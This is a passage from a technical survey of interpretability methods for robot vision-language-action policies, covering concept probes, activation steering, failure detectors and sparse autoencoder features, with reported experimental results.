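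Labelling also takes work. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) reduced it by using known links between concepts. In its simplified Minecraft, an agent can pick up a broken ladder only inside the storage area, so the state just before it gets the ladder is probably an example of "in the storage area". Even so, learning that one concept took 303 labels, and 381 or 382 when the link ran through intermediate concepts. The labels came from a simulated user who never made mistakes. Kambhampati and colleagues propose shared databases of common concepts, which would spread the labelling work over many users.

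A simulator is harder to do without on a robot. Hundreds of attempted lifts from arbitrary states are easy to run in a game, but on a real arm they take time and can break things. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) instead builds a model in the user's vocabulary by querying the agent, which requires an agent that can answer. The actions people name also differ from the ones a VLA outputs. "Lift" may correspond to dozens of small motion commands, so someone has to define where a lift begins and ends, or train a system to recognise it.

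### Using language models to propose concepts

Recent work on robot planning uses pretrained models for much of the naming and labelling. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of black-box robot skills and no concepts. The robot tries sequences of skills and records which ones succeed. When the current concepts don't distinguish a success from a failure of the same skill, the system shows GPT-5 the pair and prompts it for a new concept that does. The system keeps the new concept only if it helps to account for all the recorded attempts. GPT-5 also judges from images whether each concept is true. The system then groups successes by their effects and takes as preconditions the concepts that were true at the start of every success in a group, much as in the elimination method.

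In a simulated kitchen, SkillWrapper solved 74% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, compared with 81% and 58% for rules written by an expert. When GPT-5 invented concepts in batches from all the images, the figures were 23% and 2%. SkillWrapper also recognised every impossible task in the simulation, but only two-thirds of the impossible tasks on a real tabletop arm. Missing these tasks is a weakness for answering "why not" questions, which often concern plans that cannot work.

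*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose how actions change each concept, then trains the classifiers on robot data. Its reported success rates are two to four times those of methods that rely on prompting alone. *ExoPredicator* (2025) gives a vision-language model examples of successful and failed runs and asks it for concepts useful for planning, but simplifies the perception problem. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for the dialogue, so that users can ask an existing explanation system questions in ordinary language.

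These methods reduce labelling, but the classifier may no longer apply a concept the way the user would. A vision-language model might label a cup "held" as soon as the fingers touch it, while the user takes "held" to mean that the cup won't fall.

### Explaining the task and explaining the policy

Baier and colleagues distinguish explanations of an agent's decisions, of the algorithm that produced them and of the environment. The answers from Sreedharan and colleagues' method mostly describe the environment. The method would give the same answers if a completely different network produced the same plan.

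If a user asks why the robot carrying the soup didn't open its gripper earlier, the method could generate the explanation that "gripper above the basket" was false. That explanation is correct, since opening the gripper earlier would have dropped the soup on the table. The user might then expect the robot to follow the basket when it moves, but in Grant and colleagues' test it didn't. An accurate explanation of the task can therefore mislead people about the policy.

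Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their guarantee holds only if the agent reasons correctly over its own model of the task, and they warn that the explanation could otherwise create undeserved trust. They also describe a use that doesn't depend on how the agent decided. The system can give what the AI researcher Pat Langley calls a preference account, which explains only why one plan is better than another according to the system's model. This can help a person and a robot work out a plan together, but it doesn't establish why the robot acted.

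Some methods tie their explanations more closely to the policy by examining its behaviour. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) answers "why not" questions by comparing the user's scenario with runs in which the agents completed the task. The answer might be that task B may have to come before task C. This describes what these agents do, which the task may not require. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes a policy by how it differs from one the user already knows. SkillWrapper's preconditions also depend on the policy behind each skill. If a lifting policy works only when the cup is on the left, "cup on the left" becomes a precondition even though the task doesn't require it. These preconditions describe what the policy can do, but not what information it uses.

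Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that an agent's expectations cannot always be recovered after training. In their example, two routes lead to the same total reward of 2. The agent's value for the starting state is 2 whichever route it expects to take, so the expected route can't be determined from that value. They instead record, during training, how often the agent expects to visit each future state, using the same updates that produce its values. In blackjack, these records showed that a poorly trained agent stopped drawing cards early because it overestimated its risk of going bust. Because simulating the game forward shows what would happen rather than what the agent expects, it can miss such a mistake.

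*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also trains extra models alongside the agent, but uses them to estimate how different sources of reward affect the agent. The models' combined estimates differed from the agent's values by an average of 3.13% over nine test runs. Both methods need an agent that learns values and access to its training, so neither applies directly to a VLA trained only to imitate demonstrations.

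## Can human concepts be read out of the feature vectors?

The classifiers that Sreedharan and colleagues trained take the state of a game as input, so they reveal nothing about the agent's network. The same kind of classifier is called a probe when it is trained on a policy's own feature vectors. If a probe can predict from the vectors alone whether the gripper is holding the cup, the vectors must contain information about this, though the policy might not use it.

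### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe for "holding the cup", researchers run the policy, save its feature vector z at every step and label each step true or false. They then leave the policy as it is and fit only a set of weights w and a constant b in

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

where p is the predicted probability that the concept is true. For a quantity such as the height of the gripper, the prediction is simply w·z + b. The weights define a direction in the feature vectors, so a linear probe avoids the problem with single coordinates.

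The probe should be scored on episodes left out of its training, because neighbouring frames of one episode are almost identical. For true-or-false concepts, the score is usually accuracy. For quantities, it is R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0.

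Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained linear probes on all 33 sets of hidden vectors in OpenVLA while it moved a black bowl to a plate. Some probes predicted relations between objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate, and others predicted the state of the action, such as whether the robot had grasped the bowl. Accuracy was above 90% at most layers, though much lower at the first. But only the positions of the two bowls changed across the ten tasks, and the destination was always the plate. They acknowledge that this made the predictions easy. They removed labels that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames. Even so, if a label is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always predicts "false" is 95% accurate.

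### Checking whether the probe did the learning

A flexible enough probe can itself learn a concept from almost any detailed description of the scene. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk in a language model. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible labels, from the word's vector. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

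| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task but could also learn most of an arbitrary labelling, so its high score is weak evidence about the language model. A comparable test for a robot would give each scene or object a random label. With only ten nearly identical scenes, as in the OpenVLA experiment, a probe could memorise a lot.

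*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) used two other checks. Its probes predicted how the model's initial encoding of the scene would change, with an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 for thirty. Probes trained on the initial encoding alone did worse, so the model's layers had made something about the future easier to extract. Probes trained on shuffled labels could not predict the change. Shuffling rules out a lucky result, but it does not measure memorisation as a control task does, because shuffled labels follow no fixed rule that a probe could memorise.

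Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains a world model, meaning internal knowledge of how actions change the scene. A simpler explanation is that the policy performs familiar tasks in familiar ways, so a vector that encodes the stage of the task and the next movement will also predict how the scene is about to change. A world model should also predict the effects of actions the policy does not choose.

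In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Jeong, Choi and colleagues tested such actions on OpenVLA-OFT. In one LIBERO task, they tried 32 different chunks of actions from each of 404 states and recorded how far two mugs moved. A probe that modeled each chunk as having the same effect in every state predicted the movements with an R² of 0.80 to 0.95. When they let the effect depend on the policy's feature vector, R² rose to between 0.90 and 0.98. The vector therefore contains information about what an action would do in the current scene, at least in this task.

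### Observable and controllable properties

Even a probe that passes every check shows only that information is present. Suppose the third coordinate of a feature vector records the table's colour, and the next layer multiplies that coordinate by zero. A probe could predict the colour perfectly, yet the colour would have no effect on the action. Grant and colleagues found a VLA whose internal vectors distinguished prompts with 99.3% accuracy while its behaviour stayed the same.

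*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from control theory to separate these questions. A property is observable at a layer if a single map recovers its value from the feature vector for every input. The map must be the same for every input because separate maps could simply store the answers. A property is controllable to a target range if a single intervention at the layer brings the robot's behaviour into the range for every input. Real networks meet neither definition exactly, so the paper reports how accurately a probe recovers a property and how often an intervention succeeds.

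Their observer is a linear probe, f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the average of the vectors for all the image patches, words and other inputs at one layer. Their controller changes x as little as possible while bringing the prediction into the target range. If the prediction is above the upper limit, the correction is

u = (upper limit − f(x)) × w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the prediction is below the lower limit, that limit takes the place of the upper one. Within the range, the correction is zero.

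For example, let the weights be (3, 4), the predicted value 0.9 and the upper limit 0.4. The prediction has to fall by 0.5, and ‖w‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, so

u = −0.5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.06, −0.08).

This changes the prediction by 3 × (−0.06) + 4 × (−0.08) = −0.5, as required. The correction has a length of 0.1, whereas changing only the first coordinate would take a shift of about 0.167, and changing only the second would take 0.125. The correction lies along w because the prediction changes fastest in that direction. To shift the average by u, the controller adds u to every vector at that layer. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that works.

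The formula guarantees only that the probe will predict 0.4, so whether the robot also behaves as intended has to be tested.

### What the probes found in four policies

Buurmeijer and colleagues probed π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens) on LIBERO and on DROID, a large dataset and hardware platform for real robot arms. They probed OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, another set of real robot recordings. The gripper's position was easy to decode, with R² between 0.81 and 1.00. R² for its orientation varied more, from 0.53 to 0.99. The probes predicted almost perfectly whether the gripper was open or closed.

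The actions were harder to decode. R² was well below that for positions and orientations when the probes predicted movement commands, and accuracy varied more for the command to open or close the gripper than for the gripper's current state. This difference matters for explanation because the gripper's position is often an input to the policy, so a probe that recovers it may show little more than that the network has retained that input.

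Action scores fell by about a third from LIBERO to DROID, while scores for the robot's state barely changed. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that policies trained on scripted simulated demonstrations learn a more rigid link between state and action, and note that commands in real recordings are noisier. In an earlier workshop abstract, they had reported that actions were poorly separable in OpenVLA but accurately recoverable in π0.5. The fuller study finds a larger gap between simulated and real data than between types of model. However, it tested OpenVLA on a different dataset from the other models, with a single image and no joint readings, so it cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

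### Steering with a probe

Steering means changing a policy's feature vectors while it runs to change its behaviour. Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5 by computing the smallest correction each time the policy processed new input. In one test, a simulated robot had to lift an object either no more than 10 cm or at least 20 cm while carrying it. Steering greatly increased how often the robot kept to the limit, and task success stayed high. Changing the prompt had little effect, and generating 100 candidate motions and picking the best one met either limit in fewer than 10% of runs. Directly clipping the motion commands also worked well, so steering may be unnecessary for a simple geometric limit.

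Clipping helps less with choices such as where to grasp an object. In the next tests, the comparison method, from Häon and colleagues, overwrites the activations of selected neurons. The wine bottle task was simulated, with 100 runs per method, and the other tasks used a real arm, with 50 per method.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified π0.5 | Changed prompt | Häon and colleagues' method | Probe-based steering |
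|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick banana, not fork, for blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick glass bowl, not plastic, for oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The robot still grasped the mug in every run, so steering changed the grip without making the robot less likely to pick it up. In the blender and oven tasks, Buurmeijer and colleagues tested only whether the robot handled the object it had chosen, which it did under every method, and not whether it could go on to complete the task. Steering added about 1% to the policy's computing time. But the robot still left a finger in the coffee in about a quarter of the steered runs, and the researchers do not claim any safety guarantee.

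A direction that predicts a property well can also be the wrong one for controlling it. Jeong and colleagues changed OpenVLA-OFT's last feature vectors, which feed the layers that produce the action. Steering along the direction that encoded an object's current position often moved the object the wrong way. When they tried to bring the white mug closer to a plate, it ended up 11.3 mm further away. The policy may have responded as if the mug were already closer, though their experiment does not establish this. They then used the action layers to calculate which change in the vector would produce an action with the desired effect. Steering along that direction brought the mug 11.9 mm closer. Directions found this way worked consistently in 138 of 140 states across seven quantities, while random directions had little effect.

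### Predicting failure

Probes can also help stop a robot before it makes a mistake. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes on π0.5's action expert to predict the direction of movement and the state of the gripper. They then used the probes' confidence to predict whether a LIBERO task would fail. Confidence about direction was the strongest signal they found, while confidence about the gripper was less useful. A comparison with probes trained on random labels indicated that the meaning of the direction labels mattered.

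Most failure detectors skip the intermediate concept and predict failure directly. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success from 57 to 17 runs out of 100. Within the failed runs, a linear probe scored a step shortly before the failure higher than another step about 97% of the time, compared with 69% when the image was shifted instead of covered. The training and test runs shared tasks and starting positions, so the probe may have learned to recognise how far a familiar run had progressed.

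When used to trigger alarms, the probe's scores also produced frequent warnings on unaltered images, an average of 3.32 per run. Some may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 such runs, but an operator would probably start to ignore the alarms.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained their detector only on the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it would not simply learn what a failed task looks like. They tested it on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. When the simulated task required a skill missing from the training data, the detector caught 39% of failures in time, averaged across settings that wrongly flagged up to 40% of successful runs. SAFE, an earlier detector that also uses internal vectors, caught 30%. On new tasks with a real arm, their detector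 caught 26% and SAFE caught 25%.

Podolinsky and colleagues also set the alarm threshold to meet both a limit on false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If the data could not support both targets, the procedure returned no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs. Whenever it returned one, both targets held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on false alarms held only 40% to 86% of the time, depending on the target.

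How far an operator can trust an alarm also depends on how often the policy fails. If a fraction π of runs fail, the detector catches at least a fraction β of them and it flags at most a fraction α of successful runs, then the probability that an alarm is correct is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

Suppose 20% of runs fail, and the detector catches 60% of the failures but also flags 20% of the successful runs. Then only 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16) ≈ 43% of alarms are correct. This share would be smaller for a more reliable policy, because fewer runs would fail.

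The detector of Podolinsky and colleagues has 6.6 million parameters and a memory of earlier steps, so it could learn a lot by itself. A good score is therefore weaker evidence that the policy represents its own impending failure, though this doesn't matter if the detector is only used to stop the robot. *VLAConf* (2026) takes a related approach, estimating the probability of success from how closely the internal vectors match those from successful demonstrations.

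### Steering without naming a concept

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, improve a policy's behaviour without first identifying any human concept. They run the policy 15 times on a task, sort the runs into successes and failures, and record vectors from one layer of the action expert. For each group they build a conceptor, a filter that keeps directions in which the vectors vary a lot and weakens the others. If the variance along a direction is λ, the filter multiplies that direction by

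λ / (λ + 1/a²)

where a setting a controls how much the filter lets through. With a = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its strength and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%.

COAST combines the two filters to favour directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures. In the simple case where both filters have the same axes, a direction that the success filter multiplies by s and the failure filter by f gets the combined value

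1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1).

For a direction with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the result is 0.73. For a second direction with both values at 0.9, it is only 0.10, because that direction is just as prominent when the robot fails. COAST then blends the filtered vector with the original to limit disruption to the policy. At half strength, the first direction keeps 87% of its size and the second keeps 55%.

On ten long LIBERO tasks, COAST raised π0.5's average success rate from 43% to 80%. A filter built only from successes reached 63%, and steering along the average difference between successes and failures reached 47%. Additional training on the same 15 runs lowered success to 40%. These figures come from a partly trained version of π0.5, because the finished policy failed too rarely to provide failure examples. COAST helped fully trained GR00T N1.5 less, raising its success rate from 59% to 75% in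 RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens. On three real-robot tasks, with 15 trials each, COAST raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 40 percentage points.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the policy already contains the information it needs to succeed but the action expert does not fully use it. The filter may also help by damping activity that disrupts the movement. Either way, an engineer can use COAST to improve the robot without learning whether it now attends more closely to the basket, grips harder or approaches from a different angle.

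Engineers can therefore control a policy without being able to explain it, even when they choose the behaviour themselves. To make the robot favour the handle of the coffee mug, an engineer could sort the runs by grip instead of by success and build the filter in the same way. If the filter worked, the engineer still wouldn't know whether the policy was responding to the handle or to something that usually goes with it, such as the angle of the wrist.

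## Can the vectors be split into parts that people can name?

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already thought of and labelled. Another approach is to split the feature vectors into parts and then look for names for them, which could reveal concepts that nobody thought to test for. The parts can be the network's own neurons, or directions that a separate network finds.

### Reading neurons through words

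Every layer of a transformer includes a feed-forward layer, which processes one vector at a time. Its output is a weighted sum:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each neuron has one vector v, which stays fixed after training, and only its activation a depends on the input. The vectors belong to the same space as those from which a language model computes word probabilities, so Häon and colleagues applied that computation directly to each v and listed the words it made most likely. One neuron in the fifteenth layer of π0 gives "tough", "strength" and "strongest", and one in the eighteenth gives Spanish first names. They counted a list as having a theme if at least four of its top 30 entries followed a common pattern. Vocabulary entries that stand for movements appeared in every layer, most often in the last, so the policy doesn't seem to work out the task in words before planning the movement.

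To test whether the themes affect behaviour, the researchers chose groups of 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA whose lists were about "fast" or "slow", and held their activations at a fixed value between 2 and 20 while the robot worked. They ran each setting ten times on each of the ten multi-step tasks in LIBERO-Long. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, and 148.54% further in the most extreme setting. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so at least one difference was close to zero and slightly in the wrong direction.

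A difference between the effects of the "fast" and "slow" neurons also doesn't show which set changed the movement, and in a test with a real arm, only the "slow" neurons clearly did. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on demonstrations in which a UR5 arm moved a toy seal at three different speeds or lifted a toy penguin to three different heights, with instructions that never mentioned speed or height. They then amplified six neurons for each concept and compared ten runs of each version. Amplifying the "slow" and "low" neurons produced the slowest and lowest movements, and worked better than adding such words to the instruction. Amplifying six random neurons made little difference, and amplifying the "fast" and "high" neurons produced movements much like the unmodified policy's. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified policy's actions while the researchers recorded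 what the other versions would have done, so the test doesn't cover what happens once slower movements change the camera images.

The word lists are a loose guide to what a neuron does. Three of the six "slow" neurons had lists about safety, because the researchers had also searched for "safe". Two of the "low" neurons had "high" near the top of their lists, so they may represent height in general. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried the method on another robot and a version of π0.5 in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They gave the instruction "Approach the chips" and amplified neurons whose lists were about red or yellow. Over ten runs per condition, the results overlapped with those from amplifying random neurons, while naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect. This was not an exact repeat of the earlier work, because π0.5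 passes its language model's output through an action expert, and colour may be harder to steer this way than speed. Still, the method also gave uneven results in the wine bottle and glass bowl tests.

Häon and colleagues acknowledge that single neurons work poorly for concepts spread across many neurons. They chose neurons because the alternative, a sparse autoencoder, needs a lot of data to train.

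### Rebuilding a vector from a few directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each feature vector from a small number of them. For a feature vector x, it computes

a = TopK(Wx + b)

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

The encoder, made up of W and b, gives each direction in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction d by its remaining score and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many recorded vectors. An SAE feature is one of these directions together with its activation, which is its score after TopK.

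Suppose the feature vector is (1.12, 1.66), the dictionary has three directions, and k is 1. In this simplified example, the encoder multiplies the matching coordinates of the vector and each direction, then adds the products.

| SAE feature | Direction | Score | Activation after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1.12 | 0 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 1.66 | 0 |
| Third | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

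The reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). It differs from the original by (−0.08, 0.06), so the squared error is 0.0064 + 0.0036 = 0.01. Both coordinates of the vector are large, but one SAE feature accounts for nearly all of it. If that feature is active whenever the gripper is carrying something, a person might name it "carrying".

Nothing in the training refers to grippers or any other concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which concerns language models, treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, and cautions that an SAE may not find every feature. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary and the value of k. Jin and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,768 directions for OpenVLA's vectors of 4,096 numbers, with about 64 active at a time. In OpenVLA's deeper layers, more than 90% of the directions were never active.

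### Memorised and general features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on several layers of π0.5 and OpenVLA. They averaged the vectors for all the image patches and words at each time step, so every SAE feature had one activation per step. When they compared a sample of 120 features with the robot's camera images, 95 consistently matched an event or something visible. But many features matched only one scene or a single demonstration.

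They computed statistics for each feature so that thousands could be sorted automatically. Episode coverage is the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once. Onset count is the average number of times the feature switches on per episode, among episodes in which it is active. A feature counts as switching on when its activation passes 0.1 and as switching off only when it returns to zero, so that flickering is ignored. For example, the activations 0, 0.3, 0.05, 0, 0.2, 0 contain two onsets. A feature for grasping should switch on at each grasp in many episodes, while a feature that recognises one kitchen may stay on throughout a handful of episodes.

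The researchers labelled 15 features as general and 15 as memorised for each dataset, and fitted a classifier to the labels. For LIBERO, the probability that a feature is general is 1 / (1 + e^−s), where

s = −4.20 + 1.89 × onset count + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × peak activation − 0.36 × duration

Here duration is the share of an episode that each activation lasts. With each label held out in turn, the classifier got all 30 right for LIBERO and 29 of 30 for DROID. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers had excluded ambiguous features and consulted the same statistics when choosing the labels.

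| Policy and data | SAE features in use | General | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, ten LIBERO tasks | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, 40 LIBERO tasks | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |

The shares for π0.5 cover four layers of its vision-language part and probably overstate memorisation. One LIBERO feature is active in 73% of episodes, always within the first 20 steps, and seems to represent the arm's starting pose. It switches on exactly once in each of those episodes, so s is about −1.02 and the classifier gives it a 27% chance of being general. By this formula, even a feature that switched on once in every episode would count as memorised unless its peak activation was close to 1 or higher. Swann and colleagues accept that the classifier misses features of this kind and recommend comparing the shares with each other instead of relying on their absolute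 values.

DROID has the lowest share of memorised features, which suggests that larger and more varied training data helps. However, the DROID and LIBERO classifiers use different weights, and the OpenVLA row also comes from a different model. A check on several versions of π0.5 trained on DROID found a much smaller effect. The median probability that a feature was general was 0.190 early in training and about 0.18 later. It was 0.206 in a version trained with knowledge insulation, which stops the training of the action expert from altering the language model.

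Researchers can also consider memorisation when judging an SAE. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) train SAEs on models that drive cars from camera images, and score each SAE by how well its features predict the car's speed, acceleration and driving command. They lower the score if the features also reveal which recording a scene came from.

Some of the general features in π0.5 clearly affected the robot. Swann and colleagues steered it by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to every vector at its layer. They chose the strength by hand instead of using the smallest correction a probe would allow. One feature is normally active while the gripper lines up above an object. When they strengthened it, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up. Another is active while the robot carries something to its destination. When they strengthened that one, the arm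 skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, and in the alphabet soup task it pushed the basket out of the way. Each result held across three tasks in simulation. Grant and colleagues also describe a test by Swann's group on real DROID hardware, where SAE features changed which object π0.5 chose when the instruction was empty.

Swann and colleagues report that many other features with equally clean activation patterns had little effect or unpredictable effects. Steering memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes seemed to reproduce a memorised movement.

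### When a good reconstruction breaks the policy

Averaging the vectors at each time step makes SAE features easier to match with video, but it may discard information the policy needs. Grant and colleagues tested this by replacing a running policy's vectors with the SAE's reconstruction. In π0.5's action expert, each of the 50 future actions in a chunk has its own vector. When they averaged these vectors before applying the SAE, the success rate on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstruction had an R² above 0.95. They explain that the average no longer distinguishes between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

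The effect of averaging depends on the model. In a comparison of SAEs trained on separate and averaged vectors, averaging reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success from 80% to 7%, while SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, stayed at about 67% and X-VLA improved from 51% to 80%. The effect also depends on how the researchers put the reconstruction back into the network. When they added it as an adjustment to the original vector instead of replacing the vector, averaging caused no collapse in OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA or GR00T N1.5.

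Keeping the vectors separate isn't always enough. Jin and colleagues did so in OpenVLA, and their SAE for the seventeenth layer captured 99.9% of the variance. Yet replacing the vectors with its reconstructions cut success from 68% to zero. Squared error treats every direction alike, so a tiny error can still fall along a direction that strongly affects the action. OpenVLA also picks each output number from 256 possible values, and a small disturbance can change which value it picks. In failed runs, the arm typically stalled and stayed stalled, because the next camera image showed the same scene. With reconstructions for π0.5, by contrast, success stayed above 95% at every layer tested.

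Given these results, a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a dictionary contains everything the policy uses. The results don't undermine the steering by Swann and colleagues, who added directions to the original vectors without replacing them.

### Tying features to events

Jin and colleagues start from the robot's movements, whereas Swann and colleagues looked at activations first and then searched the video for an explanation. For each rollout, Jin and colleagues pick out the fewest moments needed for straight lines between the gripper's positions to stay close to its actual path. They usually find four to seven, often at a grasp, a turn or a release. Within each task, they group moments with similar camera images, robot states and progress through the task, and keep the groups that occur in at least half of the task's rollouts. Each remaining group is an event, such as closing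 the gripper on the soup can.

Jin and colleagues then score every SAE feature by how its activation changes within five steps of an event. A high score requires a brief peak, a step up or a step down. The average level doesn't count, so a feature that is always strongly active scores zero. A vision-language model can caption the events, but the captions aren't used in the scoring. Jin and colleagues say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

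To test a feature, they removed its contribution and left the rest of the vector unchanged. In the earlier example, removing the third feature from (1.12, 1.66) subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (−0.08, 0.06), the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. They removed one feature at a time throughout each LIBERO rollout and compared features that matched events with features that were simply very active.

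| Part of the policy | Unmodified | Event features removed | Most active features removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, matching features to events helped find the features that mattered. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any high-ranking feature stopped the robot from completing the task, so that failure is not evidence that a particular feature represents grasping. In π0.5's vision-language part, no single feature mattered much.

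Several further tests by Jin and colleagues count against treating these features as concepts. They chose features for events in one task, then suppressed them in that task and in an unrelated one. OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. For the action expert, with milder suppression, success fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points respectively. The features may support skills that many tasks share, such as reaching and releasing, or suppressing them may disrupt the policy generally.

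The researchers also compared SAE features with other directions, changing the vectors by the same amount each time. In the action expert, suppressing the chosen SAE feature lowered success from 99% to 77%. A direction from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, lowered it to 79.5%, and a random direction lowered it to 89%. Suppressing the SAE feature therefore had a larger effect than a random change of the same size, but only slightly larger than a direction found by a much simpler method. The same comparison is not very informative for OpenVLA, because none of the changes had a measurable effect at that strength.

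Suppressing features can be useful even if their names are imprecise. Motzkus and Bernhard report that suppressing SAE features associated with mistakes improved their driving models' scores, including those for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights.

### Features with several dimensions

An SAE feature can vary only in strength along one fixed direction, so it suits a property like "carrying" better than a position or an angle. Suppose a policy represents the angle of the wrist as a point on a circle, so that 0° is (1, 0), 90° is (0, 1) and 180° is (−1, 0). The circle does not lie along any single direction, so an SAE would have to cover it with several features, perhaps one for angles near 0° and another for angles near 90°, and the dictionary would not show that these features belong together.

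*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) proposes dictionaries in which each feature is a block of several directions. The encoder gives each block a few numbers instead of one, and these numbers are the coordinates of an arrow's tip. The arrow's length measures how strongly the feature is present, and the position of its tip gives the feature's value. TopK keeps the k blocks with the longest arrows. In the wrist example, a single block with two coordinates would cover every angle, and its arrow would always have a length of 1.

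The researchers trained both kinds of dictionary on about 50 million separate vectors per layer from VLAs including π0.5 and MolmoAct2, to make the SAEs a strong baseline. One block in MolmoAct2 tracks how far the gripper is open and which side of it an image patch shows, while two SAE features each covered one side. Other blocks group related objects, such as fruit and vegetables or different kinds of container. The axes within each block are arbitrary, so a person can name a block, or a region within it, but has no reason to name a single coordinate.

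In one experiment, MolmoAct2 received an instruction such as "pick up the banana and put it in the basket". The researchers changed a few features of the vector for "banana" to the values they would have if the instruction had named the apple. Over 60 trials with three pairs of objects, editing blocks redirected the robot to the new object every time, and it completed the new task in 93.3% of trials. Editing SAE features redirected it in 88.3% of trials, and it completed the task in 75.0%. Each edit used 2.3 blocks or 2.5 SAE features on average. These counts aren't directly comparable because every block has three coordinates, so the block edits could alter about seven numbers where the SAE edits altered two or three.

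SAEs did better in another test, where the researchers edited the vectors for image patches to change where the robot saw each object. On held-out cases, SAE features reproduced 97.3% of the shift in movement caused by swapping all the image activations, compared with 84.6% for blocks. When the researchers edited the target position late in the network, one feature of either kind was nearly enough. Blocks seem to suit some properties better, but the evidence doesn't support replacing SAEs altogether.

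The most practical experiment was about recovery from missed grasps. A block in π0.5 was active at 56 of 81 time steps when the robot was recovering from a missed grasp, and at none of 25 time steps when the grasp succeeded. The researchers used this block to search all of DROID and found similar moments in 6.5% of episodes. They then trained π0.5 again without letting it learn from the actions at those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training signal. If the block had identified the examples that teach recovery, the new policy should be worse at recovering.

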